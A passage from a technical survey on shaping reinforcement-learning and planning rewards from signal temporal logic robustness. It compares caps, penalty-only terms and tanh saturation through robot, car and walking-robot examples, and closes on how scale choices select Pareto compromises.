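To test whether exceeding a task's requirements makes a plan more reliable, Mehdipour and colleagues added random noise to the controls of a simulated robot that had to visit two regions. Over 100 simulations at various noise levels, the plan that maximized a smooth approximation of the minimum failed 58% of the time, and the plan that maximized the arithmetic-geometric mean failed 41% of the time. Both plans passed through the centre of each region, but the second stayed in the regions for two or three time steps instead of one, so noise at a single step was less likely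 to ruin the visit. Its lower failure rate is probably due more to this extra time than to extra distance from the regions' edges.

### Longer paths and harder braking

Ilyes and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of surplus margin in 50 simulated runs per setting. In one task, the robot had to stay within 1.5 m of a randomly moving point for 20 seconds. Planning with the arithmetic-geometric mean instead of the minimum raised the success rate from 80% to 98% and the average path length from 5.1 m to 6.9 m. The extra travel helped in this task because it kept the robot closer to the centre of the allowed region, where it could tolerate more movement of the target.

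In the other task, the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding fixed obstacles and a randomly moving person.

| | Minimum | Arithmetic-geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 6.0 m | 7.6 m |
| Average closest distance to the person | 0.24 m | 0.40 m |
| Average ordinary robustness | 0.077 | 0.046 |
| Successful runs | 68% | 72% |

The path became 26% longer, and only two more runs out of 50 succeeded, which could easily be chance. Path length and robustness are averaged over successful runs. The robot stayed further from the person but passed closer to the fixed obstacles at the start, so its smallest margin fell. When margins are averaged, extra margin in one place can make up for a thinner margin in another.

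As in the obstacle example, *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) combines robustness with a task cost. Its car planner minimizes the ordinary driving cost minus a weight times the robustness of three German motorway rules, which cover safe distance, unnecessary braking and the speed limit. In one recorded scene where the human driver followed too closely, adding robustness made the planned car brake to restore the distance. The car tended to brake harder with hand-written margins than with margins based on simulated future trajectories. The hand-written margins leave out relevant information. For example, the one for whether two cars share a lane uses only their positions and ignores their relative speed. How cautiously the car drives can therefore depend on how the designer measures the margin, as well as on the weight given to robustness.

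None of these experiments varies only the weight on robustness, so they do not directly measure the detour in the obstacle example. They also test planners, which optimize each trajectory by calculation instead of learning a policy. Studies of learned policies often treat higher robustness as a success. Bozkurt and colleagues report that their method achieves both higher robustness and higher satisfaction rates than earlier ones. The satisfaction rate measures how often the agent did the task, but robustness could also increase because the agent kept a larger margin than the task required.

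## Clipping the margin and paying only for violations

A designer can keep an agent from seeking surplus margin by not rewarding it beyond some limit. Clipping replaces every value beyond a limit with the limit itself. It has three common forms, where r is a margin or a robustness value and m is a positive limit.

| Form | Formula | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Upper cap | min(r, m) | surplus up to m, and violations in full |
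| Symmetric clip | max(−m, min(r, m)) | surplus up to m, and violations up to m |
| Penalty-only | min(r, 0) | violations in full, and no surplus |

In the obstacle example, where 1 m of clearance was enough, the robot passed at 3.9 m with a clearance weight of λ = 1 and at 7.4 m with λ = 5. With a cap of 0.5 m on the surplus, and d as its closest distance to the obstacle, the reward becomes

λ min(d − 1, 0.5) − path length

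Up to d = 1.5 m, this reward is the same as before, and it is still rising at 1.5 m with either weight. Beyond 1.5 m, only the path length changes, so the reward falls. The robot therefore passes at 1.5 m with both weights, on a path of 20.2 m, and would do so for any λ above about 0.31. It also passes at 1.5 m on the 40 m trip, where λ = 1 previously gave 7.8 m.

The cap does not correct for a weight that is too small. With λ = 0.1, the robot never reaches the cap, so it still passes at 0.5 m and violates the requirement.

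### What the agent no longer learns

Above the cap, the gradient is zero and trajectories with different robustness get the same score. With a cap of 0.1, the delivery robot's trajectories A and B both score 0.1, although A's robustness is 0.2. The designer may want this, because another part of the reward, such as energy use, then determines which of two acceptable trajectories scores higher.

The agent also has no reason to prepare for errors larger than the cap m. With the random error in the obstacle example, a cap of 0.5 metres leaves a 5% chance of passing within 1 metre of the obstacle. A penalty-only reward would make the robot plan for exactly 1 metre and fail half the time. If the agent can reach the cap, its best trajectories are the same as if the requirement were h(x) ≥ m. A 1-metre requirement with the surplus capped at 0.5 metres therefore acts as a 1.5-metre requirement.

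A symmetric clip also removes the gradient for large violations. Suppose the delivery robot starts 20 m from its goal, with a goal margin of −19.5 m. If the designer clips at 1 m, the margin stays at −1 until the robot comes within 1.5 m of the goal, so an untrained robot gets no credit for driving most of the way there.

If the margin is clipped at a very small limit, the reward depends only on whether the formula holds. *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (Ikemoto and Ushio, 2022) uses such a reward to keep the sum of rewards from growing without bound. In the paper's simulation, an agent without pre-training stayed far below the required total, while one with pre-training came close to it.

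### Capping before averaging over episodes

When an agent maximizes average robustness over many situations, capping the robustness can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy has a robustness of 3, 3 and −1 from three equally likely starting points, and another has 0.5 from all three. The first has the higher average, 1.67 against 0.5, although it fails a third of the time. With a cap of 0.5, the first policy's average drops to 0, while the more reliable policy's average stays at 0.5.

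Meng and Fan (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control*, use an upper cap for this reason. They train a neural network to plan for simulated cars, ships and robots from randomly sampled starting states, and maximize the average of min(ρ, 0.5). The cap directs training towards "hard" trajectories instead of further improving "easy" ones. In practice they minimize

max(0, 0.5 − ρ)

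which equals 0.5 − min(ρ, 0.5) and so has the same solutions. If this loss reaches zero, the plan satisfies the formula from every sampled start. (During training they replace ρ with a smooth approximation.) When the task also has a performance goal, such as getting somewhere quickly, they add a second loss and weight the two. They acknowledge that the weighted sum cannot guarantee satisfaction, which is the problem the robot had with λ = 0.1.

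### The same clip on every predicate

Applying the same clip to every predicate does not help with mismatched units, even though it brings all margins into the same range.

Let g be any nondecreasing function that is odd, meaning that g(−r) = −g(r). Applying g to every margin h(x(t)) changes the robustness of every formula φ from ρ(φ, t) to g(ρ(φ, t)).

The proof is by induction on the formula. The claim is true of a single predicate by construction. For a larger formula, we assume that it is true of the parts and check each operator:

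- **Not:** −g(ρ(φ, t)) = g(−ρ(φ, t)), because g is odd.
- **And:** min(g(a), g(b)) = g(min(a, b)), because a nondecreasing function never puts the smaller number above the larger one.
- **Or:** max(g(a), g(b)) = g(max(a, b)), for the same reason.
- **Always and eventually:** these take a minimum or maximum over the sampled moments, so the arguments for "and" and "or" apply. In continuous time, g must also be continuous.
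- **Until:** this combines minimums and maximums, and g passes through each of them in turn.

Like tanh, the symmetric clip is odd and nondecreasing, so clipping every margin at m gives the same score as clipping the final robustness at m.

For the delivery robot, switching the speed from m/s to km/h changed the preferred trajectory from A to B. Clipping every margin at the same limit can produce a tie between two trajectories, but it can never reverse the preference. With a limit of 0.25, A still wins in m/s, by 0.2 to 0.1, and B still wins in km/h, by 0.25 to 0.2. With a limit of 0.15, the two tie in km/h.

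*Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) surveys functions that combine several numbers into one. Among the continuous ones on an open interval, only combinations of minimum and maximum have this property of commuting with every increasing one-to-one rescaling of the interval, when the same rescaling applies to all inputs. An average doesn't have this property, because rescaling can change which of two sets of numbers has the higher average. For example, (3, 5) has an average of 4 and (1, 8) has an average of 4.5. A rescaling that sends 3 to 4 and 5 to 7 but leaves 1 and 8 unchanged raises the first average to 5.5 and leaves the second at 4.5.

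If each input can be rescaled separately, the only continuous functions whose comparisons stay the same are constants and functions of a single input. Weymark and Tsui reached a similarly restrictive result when they let each margin have its own unit and be positive or negative.

### Where clipping changes the comparison

The result no longer applies when predicates have different limits. When requirements are joined by "and", however, separate upper caps on their margins have the same effect as capping the ordinary robustness at the smallest of those caps. Caps of 0.3 m, 0.2 m/s and 0.5 m on the delivery robot's margins are thus equivalent to one cap of 0.2 on its score.

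Setting a separate lower limit for each predicate's margin can change which predicate determines the score. In the example from Sato and colleagues, an engine margin of −300 hid the difference between an input that reached third gear and one with a gear margin of −2. If the designer clips the engine margin at a minimum of −1, the input that missed third gear scores −2 and the one that reached it scores −1, so the score reflects the progress. But reducing the engine speed then doesn't raise the score until the excess is below 1 rpm.

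When a formula negates a predicate whose margin has a one-sided cap, the cap limits the penalty for violations instead of the reward for surplus margin, because the cap is not an odd function. Suppose a formula keeps a robot more than 1 m from a person by negating the predicate 1 − p ≥ 0, where p is the distance in metres, and the predicate's margin is capped above at 0.5. At p = 4, the margin is −3, which the cap leaves unchanged, so after negation the robot still receives a reward of 3. At p = 0.2, the margin is 0.8, which the cap lowers to 0.5, so the penalty for coming too close shrinks from 0.8 to 0.5. Writing the requirement as p − 1 > 0, without the negation, avoids the problem.

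Sums, averages and smooth versions of the minimum are also exceptions. Under the arithmetic-geometric mean, margins of 0.2 and 1.0 score 0.55. Capping that score at 0.3 gives 0.30, but capping each margin at 0.3 first gives 0.25, because the large margin then compensates less for the small one. Capping first can also restore the correct sign. The plain average of −0.2 and 1.0 is 0.4, which hides the violation, but capping each margin at 0.1 first gives −0.05. The order also matters in Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's cart-pole experiment, where they use a version of robustness that stays between 0 and 1, multiplying scores for "and" and adding them for "or".

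### Penalizing violations and ignoring surplus

When the agent receives its robustness at every step, an upper cap reduces the incentive to go slowly but doesn't remove it. A cap of 0.05 lowers the delivery robot's total from 4 to 1 on the 20-second trip and from 12 to 3 on the 60-second trip, so the slow trip still has the higher total. With a penalty-only reward, both trips total 0. Surplus at some steps also can no longer make up for a violation at another. Nine steps at 2 and one at −3 now total −3, while ten steps at 1 total 0. But because every satisfying trajectory gets the same total, the agent needs a separate reward for its task.

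*Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Qian and Mitsch, 2023) combines a penalty of this kind with a driving reward. The safety requirement comes from a hybrid systems model, which describes a controller's discrete decisions and the continuous motion that follows. A method called ModelPlex turns a model that engineers have proved safe into a monitor, a formula that checks whether the model allows the agent's chosen action. The monitor combines inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", and Qian and Mitsch score it with minimums and maximums, much as in STL. However, they leave an equality such as a = −B out of the minimum when it holds, because its margin can never be positive and would cap the "and" at zero, hiding any positive margins in the other conditions.

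The agent always receives the driving reward, and the monitor's negative robustness is added only when the monitor is violated. Qian and Mitsch drop positive robustness because it is largest deep inside the safe region, so rewarding it may encourage "overly cautious" actions that reduce progress.

The influence of safety then depends on the relative size of the safety and driving terms. If the driving reward penalizes slowness by up to 1 per step, the agent may lose less reward by speeding slightly than by obeying the limit. Qian and Mitsch therefore subtract a further constant at least as large as the largest driving penalty. In their experiments, the safety term is min(0, robustness) − 1.

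They also propose scaling functions that change the size of the robustness r but keep its sign, with C(0) = 0.

| Purpose | C(r) when r > 0 | C(r) when r ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong penalty | r | r³ |
| Boundary preference | 1/r | r |
| Distance preference | exp(−(r − 1.5)²) | r |

The "strong penalty" cubes violations, so it is stronger only for those larger than 1 and shrinks smaller ones, turning −0.5 into −0.125. For speed limits, Qian and Mitsch use a version that takes the cube root of violations smaller than 1 and cubes larger ones, which turns −0.5 into −0.79 and −2 into −8.

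The boundary preference is meant to make a car drive close to the speed limit without exceeding it. Its reward is 10 at a margin of 0.1 and 100 at a margin of 0.01, and is highest just before a violation. The distance preference peaks at a chosen margin, here 1.5, and could suit a designer who wants a car to stay some way below the limit.

Neither preference is nondecreasing, so it matters whether the designer applies it to the total or to each predicate. If two predicates with margins of 0.2 and 0.5 are joined by "and", the total is the smaller margin, 0.2, and the boundary preference gives 1/0.2 = 5. If the designer applies the preference to each predicate first, it gives 5 and 2, and the minimum is 2, which comes from the larger margin.

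### A train-protection model in a car simulator

To test these rewards, Qian and Mitsch adapted a model of a train protection system to LongiControl, a simulator in which an agent controls a car's acceleration along a road. The limits were 50 km/h for the first 250 m, 80 km/h up to 500 m, 40 km/h up to 750 m, and 50 km/h after that. The model requires full braking once the distance to the next limit is no more than

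(v² − w²)/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + vε)

where v is the current speed, w the next limit, A and B the largest acceleration and braking, and ε the time between decisions. The first part is the braking distance from v to w. The second allows for the car accelerating for one more interval before it brakes. With the simulator's values of 3 m/s² and 0.1 s, a car going from 80 to 40 km/h has to start braking about 66 m ahead.

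The baseline reward penalized slow driving, energy use, jerky acceleration and speeding. The new versions replaced the speeding penalty with the monitor's score. One configuration required the car to meet each new speed limit before its zone began. The other, deliberately "unusual", required the car to meet each limit only by the end of its zone, to show how far the model could shape the agent's behaviour.

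The penalty-only agents left a larger gap to the speed limit than the baseline agent did, even though they received no reward for it. Dropping positive robustness did not make them drive right at the limit. A likely reason is that a car with slightly random actions has to aim below the limit to avoid the penalty, and the constant of 1 makes the penalty large even for a tiny violation. The baseline agent's learning rate was also ten times higher, so the reward was not the only difference.

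The larger gap did not guarantee safety. In the ordinary configuration, some penalty-only agents exceeded the limit when the next limit was lower, and Qian and Mitsch suggest scaling up the penalty to address this. In the unusual configuration, the agent whose reward emphasized speed reached 80 km/h shortly before the 40 km/h zone and violated its monitor as it entered. Two other agents trained in that configuration, one with the plain penalty and one with a reward for changes in robustness, did not violate theirs. This suggests that the scaling caused the violation, though the results average only five evaluation runs.

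### Holding robustness inside a band

Some rewards set bounds on robustness that change over time. Saxena, Sandeep and Jagtap (2022), in *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, take the part of a formula inside its temporal operator, compute its robustness ρ in the current state, and try to keep it in the band

ρ_max − γ(t) < ρ < ρ_max

Here ρ_max is the highest robustness that any state can have, and γ(t) is a "funnel" that shrinks exponentially. The lower edge starts at the worst possible robustness and reaches zero when the requirement has to hold, which for "always" is the start of its interval. The agent's reward is its height above the lower edge:

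ρ + γ(t) − ρ_max

No state can exceed the upper edge, so it does not cap the reward, which keeps rising up to the best attainable margin. A robot that had to stay between 2 and 5 units from a point settled in the middle of the ring, where the margin is largest. In another task, staying within 1 unit of a point, it achieved a robustness of 0.938 out of a possible 1. The lower edge keeps rising after it passes zero. For a pendulum with a tolerance of 0.05, the edge approaches 0.04, so the agent eventually loses reward unless it stays within about 0.01 of the target.

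When only one requirement is active at a time, the funnel adds an amount to the reward that depends only on the time. In episodes of fixed length, every trajectory gets the same addition, so the funnel cannot change which policy is best. But when Saxena and colleagues removed the funnel, a robot that had to visit two circles in turn did not learn the task. The funnel may have made learning easier. The reward may instead have been capped at zero, as in their pseudocode for overlapping requirements, which takes the minimum of the rewards and zero. In that case the reward was never positive, and the funnel determined when the robot had to start making progress.

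Jagabathula and colleagues, who constrain the state to a moving tube, also reward surplus margin, so the reward is highest at the tube's centre. For a box-shaped tube, they take the signed distance to the nearer wall in each dimension, multiply it by a user-chosen gain, and add the results. Because the terms are summed, a cart 0.2 m outside its bounds with its pole 0.25 radians inside would still receive a reward of 0.05 if both gains were 1. Their trained cart briefly left the tube between 10 and 12 seconds before the policy steered it back. They do not test whether the sum was responsible, and penalizing each dimension separately would rule out that explanation.

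### Safety margins in temporal behavior trees

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner use both kinds of payment in one reward. A temporal behavior tree has STL formulas at its leaves and joins them with operators such as "first this, then that" or "at least two of these". The agent earns the change in the whole tree's robustness, without any clipping. At each step it also receives

β × the sum of min(0, current margin) over the safety requirements

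so this second term penalizes a violation for as long as it lasts and gives nothing for extra safety.

Extra safety can still raise the final robustness. In one task, a simulated point mass had to come within 0.5 units of a goal and always stay more than 0.5 units from hazards. The robustness is the smaller of the goal and hazard margins, so extra clearance raises it only when the hazard margin is smaller. The goal margin cannot exceed 0.5, so the agent gains nothing from staying more than 1 unit from the hazards.

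On this task, agents trained with the penalty satisfied the specification in 64% of test episodes, averaged over 20 training runs, while those trained without it never did. Success also depended on the penalty's weight, β, and was 20% with β = 0.1 and 72% with β = 1. In a grid world, removing the penalty made no difference, because hitting an obstacle ended the episode before the agent could receive it.

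When robustness is uncapped, a high reward is weaker evidence that a policy satisfies the specification. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove that the probability of satisfying it is at least E[U]/U\*, where U is the final robustness less any safety penalties and U\* is its largest attainable value. They note that a policy with a wide margin most of the time and an occasional violation can outscore one that always succeeds narrowly. For the policy that always succeeds, with a robustness of 0.5 from every start and a U\* of 3, the bound guarantees only a 17% probability of success.

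A cap improves the bound. The capped robustness is at most m when the agent succeeds and at most zero when it fails, so the probability of success is at least

E[min(ρ, m)] / m

With m = 0.5, this gives 100% for the same policy.

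## Smooth saturation with tanh

Clipping leaves a corner at the limit and no gradient beyond it. Saturation replaces the corner with a curve by passing the margin through a bounded function whose slope falls gradually. The usual choice is the hyperbolic tangent,

tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ)

which rises from −1 to 1 and passes through zero at x = 0. With a margin h and a scale s, the score is tanh(h/s), and its slope is

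(1/s) sech²(h/s), where sech(x) = 2/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ)

Near zero, tanh(h/s) is almost the same as h/s. Further out, each additional s of margin divides the slope by about 7.4, or e².

| h/s | tanh(h/s) | Slope relative to the slope at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.0099 |

For negative margins the scores change sign and the slopes are the same.

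In the obstacle example, the robot had to pass at least 1 m from an obstacle halfway along a 20 m trip. With d as its closest distance, the reward becomes

λ tanh((d − 1)/s) − path length

With s = 0.5 m, the robot passes at about 1.75 m when λ = 1 and at 2.1 m when λ = 5, compared with 3.9 m and 7.4 m under the unlimited margin. Because the slope of tanh falls exponentially, multiplying λ by k moves the robot only about (s/2) ln k farther out. On the 40 m trip with λ = 1, the robot passes at 1.9 m instead of 7.8 m. Unlike the cap, tanh still scores the safer of two acceptable paths slightly higher.

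Like a cap, tanh favours reliable policies when the agent maximizes an average over episodes. With s = 1, the policy with robustness 3, 3 and −1 gets an average reward of 0.41, and the one with 0.5 from every start gets 0.46.

### A limit on the penalty

The same curve flattens the penalty for violations, which is often a mistake. Suppose the robot must pass at least 5 m from the obstacle, with λ = 1 and s = 0.5 m. The penalty for a violation cannot exceed 1, and even a path with ample surplus would gain less than 2 over the worst violation. The detour adds about 3.1 m to the path, which outweighs that gain, so the robot drives straight through the obstacle.

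Once the weight λ exceeds about 2.2, the best path becomes a detour, and with λ = 5 it passes 5.7 m from the obstacle. An agent that improves its path in small steps from the straight line may never find this detour, because each step outward lowers the reward until the robot is about 4.1 m from the obstacle. Up to that distance, the added path length lowers the reward by more than the tanh term raises it.

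Because tanh is bounded, it also penalizes severe failures only slightly more than moderate ones. The penalty for a violation of 10s is only 31% larger than for a violation of s, so an agent that faces some risk of failure has little reason to make the failure milder. Surplus robustness at some steps can also still make up for a violation at another. With s = 1, nine steps with a robustness of 2 and one with −3 give a total reward of 7.68, while ten steps with a robustness of 1 give 7.62.

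### Vanishing gradients and rounding

A policy far from satisfaction gets almost no guidance, even when no other objective competes with the requirement. If the delivery robot starts 20 m from its goal and s = 1 m, driving the first metre towards the goal raises the score by less than 10⁻¹⁵. Driving from 1.5 m to 0.5 m away raises it by 0.76.

In exact arithmetic, tanh gives different margins different scores, but computers store a limited number of digits. In the 32-bit format common in machine learning, tanh rounds to exactly −1 once the violation exceeds about nine times the scale. The delivery robot therefore gets the same score everywhere beyond about 9.5 m from its goal. The threshold is about nineteen times the scale in 64-bit arithmetic and about four and a half times the scale in 16-bit half precision.

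How much this hurts depends on the algorithm. A search that uses only rankings, such as CMA-ES, can work with tiny differences until rounding turns them into ties. An algorithm that averages noisy rewards loses these differences in the noise much earlier. Rescaling the whole reward during training enlarges small differences, but also enlarges the noise and every other reward term.

Methods that differentiate the robustness can also lose their gradient when a smooth minimum spreads it over many moments. *SparseMax-dSTL* (2026) considers a robot arm that enters a forbidden zone for a third of a second and otherwise waits at its edge. The violation covers fewer than twenty of the hundreds or thousands of recorded moments, and the paper requires that their share of the gradient not vanish as the wait gets longer. If the designer also applies tanh to the smooth minimum, the chain rule multiplies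 that share by the slope of tanh, so either factor can remove the signal if it is close to zero.

### Saturating only the positive side

The designer can limit surplus without limiting penalties by using

tanh(h/s) when h > 0, and h/s when h ≤ 0

Both pieces have slope 1/s at zero, so they join without a corner. The next table applies three clearance terms to the 5 m requirement, with s = 0.5 m. Its last column gives the distance the robot reaches by starting from the straight line and making small improvements.

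| Clearance term | Best path, λ = 1 | Best path, λ = 5 | Small improvements, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited margin, λh | 3.9 m | 7.4 m | 7.4 m |
| tanh on both sides | 0 m | 5.7 m | 0 m |
| tanh on the positive side only | 5.2 m | 5.7 m | 5.7 m |

The one-sided version satisfies the requirement with both weights and has no false peak at the straight line. It does not guarantee satisfaction, because with a small enough λ the detour would still lose more reward than it gains. The safety penalty that Krsmanović and Finkbeiner use goes further and ignores surplus altogether.

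One-sided saturation again leaves penalties for large violations unbounded, so a single faulty sensor reading can produce an enormous penalty. The function is also not odd, so negating a predicate would saturate its penalty instead of its surplus, as with a one-sided cap. Applying the function to the robustness of the whole formula avoids this problem with negation.

A designer who wants bounded penalties can use a function that flattens more slowly than tanh, such as x/(1 + |x|) with x = h/s, which also stays between −1 and 1. At x = 10, its slope is still 0.8% of its slope at zero, while that of tanh is less than a millionth of a percent. This gives more guidance to a policy that is far from satisfying the requirement, but a bounded penalty can still be smaller than the reward lost by taking the detour. A larger s also extends the useful range of tanh, but it rewards more surplus.

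### What tanh does not normalize

Since tanh is odd and increasing, applying it with one common scale to every predicate preserves the robustness ranking of trajectories, apart from ties due to rounding. With s = 1, the delivery robot's trajectories A and B score 0.197 and 0.100 when speed is in m/s, and 0.197 and 0.291 when it is in km/h, so changing the unit still flips the preference from A to B. To change the relative weight of clearance and speed in the minimum, the designer has to give the two predicates different scales.

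In a sum, tanh changes the balance between terms because it limits how much each can contribute. Puranic and colleagues used it for this purpose. Without a divisor, tanh turns their largest speed and steering margins, 60 mph and 1.6°, into 1.00 and 0.92, so speed's share of the sum falls from 97% to 52%. But omitting the divisor is the same as dividing each margin by one unit, so the result depends on the units chosen. If the angle is in radians, the steering margin is 0.028, tanh barely changes it, and speed again makes up 97% of the sum. A scale of 1 mph is also so small that a margin of 3 mph scores 0.995, almost the same as a margin of 60 mph.

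### Predicting formulas instead of training agents

*Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* applies tanh to each predicate, because predicates can differ greatly in size, and then uses the ordinary minimum and maximum rules. The paper calls the result normalized robustness. In one example, the margins for x ≥ 10 and x ≥ 10⁷ are about −10 and −10 million, and tanh brings both very close to −1.

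The aim was to predict how well a system satisfies a new formula from its results on other formulas, without running the system again. The method measures the similarity of two formulas by multiplying their robustness on the same random trajectory and averaging over many trajectories. This measure is the kernel in the title. A predictor then estimates the new formula's value from its similarity to formulas with known values. The predictor should treat requirements that are false everywhere as similar, and an outlier of 10 million would distort the fit.

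The paper trained and tested the predictor on 1,000 random formulas each. The table gives median errors for signals with three variables.

| | Ordinary robustness | Normalized robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Single trajectories, relative error | 0.045 | 0.006 |
| Single trajectories, absolute error | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| Average over 5,000 trajectories, relative error | 0.044 | 0.007 |
| Average over 5,000 trajectories, absolute error | 0.029 | 0.003 |

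The two columns show errors for different quantities, and squeezing values between −1 and 1 tends to shrink absolute errors by itself. Comparing how often the predictor gets the sign right is fairer, since tanh does not change signs. The predictor got the sign right more than 96% of the time with either version, and more often with normalized robustness. Later work still relies on the kernel. In *Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces* (2026), average robustness predicted from the kernel had a correlation of 0.999 with the true values, compared with 0.910 when predicted from a neural encoding of the formulas.

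These results do not carry over to rewards. A predictor benefits when two requirements that are far from being met get nearly the same value, but an agent has to learn which actions bring it closer to meeting such a requirement. If x must reach 10, raising it from 3 to 4 increases the normalized robustness by only about 0.00001.

### Rewards for walking robots

Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications*, use tanh in a reward for a simulated four-legged robot. They group the requirements into safety, following the commanded speed, and gait, and compute one robustness value μ for each group over a short window. The reward at each step is

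w₁ tanh(μ_safety) + w₂ tanh(μ_speed) + w₃ tanh(μ_gait) − effort penalty

with weights between 1.0 and 1.3. The stated purpose of tanh is to keep large robustness values from dominating.

Tanh can do that between groups but not within them, because Atasever and colleagues combine the margins in each group before applying it. The safety group contains torques in newton-metres, angles and a height. They combine margins z₁, …, z_K with a soft minimum, an average that weights each zₖ in proportion to exp(−βzₖ). No divisors appear in their formula, though a footnote mentions scale factors fitted to recordings of expert controllers.

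Without such factors, a violation could be hidden because its value is small in the chosen units. Suppose β = 1 and the robot's body is 5 cm too low, giving a height margin of −0.05 m, while the roll margin is 0.3 radians and the torque margin is 9 N·m. The soft minimum is about +0.095, and it stays positive after tanh, despite the violation. Dividing the height margin by a few centimetres before combining the margins would make the violation count for much more.

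The trained robot kept its average speed within 15% of the command in every test up to 2.0 m/s, and in 70% of tests at 2.1 m/s. A follow-up paper, *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026), used the same tanh reward with formulas written by language models. With formulas from the model Qwen 3.6 that prescribed a gait for each speed range, the robot followed all nine test speeds, up to 2.1 m/s, in every run. Both papers varied the window length, and in the follow-up, lengthening it from 1 step to 30 cut that robot's average success rate from 100% to 28%. Neither paper includes a robot trained without tanh, so the contribution of tanh is unknown.

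### Video2STL

*Video2STL*, a September 2026 system from the same group, gives every formula its own scale. A vision-language model watches a video of a task and writes STL formulas without numbers. Successful robot trajectories then supply the thresholds and time limits. For each short formula φᵢ, the system computes a smooth robustness ρᵢ over recent steps, divides it by a quantile sᵢ of |ρᵢ| in those trajectories, and averages over the n formulas:

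local reward = (1/n) Σ tanh(ρᵢ/sᵢ)

The quantile determines how much of the recorded behaviour is already saturated. If sᵢ were the median, half of the recorded values would score above 0.76 in absolute value. The paper writes the quantile level as α and uses the same symbol, set to 0.10, in a separate test for discarding formulas. If the same value applies here, nine in ten recorded values would exceed sᵢ.

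The system divides each formula's robustness by a scale after computing it, so the scale does not affect comparisons inside the formula. In the cube-pushing task, for example, "engaged" takes the smaller of two margins, one for the gripper's distance to the cube and one for the cube's movement in a single step. Both are lengths, but movement in one step is usually much smaller, so it can set the minimum whenever both conditions hold.

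*Video2STL* uses a soft minimum that always has the same sign as the ordinary minimum, so each formula's score is sound, but averaging the scores over formulas can again hide a violation.

For manipulation tasks, the agent also earns a one-time reward for each stage of a longer formula that it completes in order. This reward does not depend on the size of any margin, so it can still guide the agent when tanh is nearly flat.

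The paper tested the full reward on four simulated manipulation tasks. It compared this reward with the hand-written one supplied with each task and with Text2Reward, in which a language model writes reward code directly. "Success once" means the robot met the task's own success condition at some point in the episode.

| Average over four tasks | Success once | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| *Video2STL* | 85.8% | 67.0% |
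| Hand-written reward | 81.5% | 59.5% |
| Text2Reward | 65.0% | 42.3% |

The paper has no ablation that isolates the effect of normalization. The three rewards differ in their requirements and structure as well as their scaling, and the paper includes no agent trained on the same formulas without tanh or without the quantile scales. The walking experiments do not isolate this effect either, because they set the tanh scale of every formula to 1, though they divide some margins, such as foot clearance, by fixed lengths beforehand.

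*Video2STL* also did poorly on one task, which the averages obscure. When the robot had to stand a peg upright, it succeeded at some point in 59% of episodes but at the end in only 5%, compared with 98% and 47% for the hand-written reward. The *Video2STL* formulas required the robot to let go of the peg, which the benchmark did not. They counted the peg as upright within 15.9° of vertical, but it tips over beyond 11.8°. To remain standing, the peg therefore had to be at least 4.1° inside the threshold, and tanh reduces the reward for extra margin. *Video2STL* attributes the failure to the loose threshold and does not test whether saturation contributed.

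## How scales and limits set the priorities among requirements

For the delivery robot, scales based on ranges ranked trajectory A first, and scales based on tolerances ranked B first. A result from multi-objective optimization, the study of decisions with several conflicting goals, shows how far this influence extends. An agent that maximizes

min(h₁/s₁, h₂/s₂, …, hₙ/sₙ)

is using that field's weighted Chebyshev method, with weights 1/s₁ to 1/sₙ. In the usual version, which Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, describe, each goal has an ideal value, and the method minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from those ideals. Robustness measures from the boundary of each requirement instead, but the formula is otherwise the same.

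### Scales can select any compromise

A trajectory T is weakly Pareto optimal if no other trajectory available to the robot has a larger margin than T on every requirement. If T's margins are all positive, the designer can make T optimal by setting each requirement's scale to T's margin on that requirement.

To prove this, let T have margins h₁\*, …, hₙ\* and set sᵢ = hᵢ\* for every i. Each of T's normalized margins is then 1, so T scores 1. A trajectory that scored more than 1 would need hᵢ/hᵢ\* > 1 for every i, so all its margins would be larger than T's. No such trajectory exists, so T has the highest possible score.

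Conversely, a trajectory with the highest score is a compromise whatever the scales, because a trajectory whose margins were all larger would score higher. Among the trajectories that satisfy the formula, the designer can therefore reach exactly the compromises by varying the scales.

Assume that A and B are both compromises. If the scales are A's margins (0.2 m for clearance, 0.5 m/s for speed and 0.3 m for the goal), A scores 1 and B scores 0.2. If the scales are B's margins, B scores 1 and A scores 0.33. Other trajectories may tie with the chosen one. For example, a trajectory with A's clearance and speed that stops closer to the goal would also score 1 in the first case.

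The margins have to be positive because surplus on one requirement doesn't count while another fails. A trajectory with margins of −1 and 2 always scores below one with margins of −0.5 and 1, even if no trajectory improves on the first in both margins.

Lin and colleagues credit the general theorem to Choo and Atkins (1983). In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove a version for reinforcement learning, in which the method compares the expected total reward for each goal. Expected robustness instead takes the minimum within each episode and then averages across episodes, which can give a very different number. If a policy's two margins are 1.0 and 0.1 in half of its episodes and 0.1 and 1.0 in the other half, each margin averages 0.55, but the average minimum is 0.1. That version of the theorem therefore does not apply directly to expected robustness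 when trajectories vary at random.

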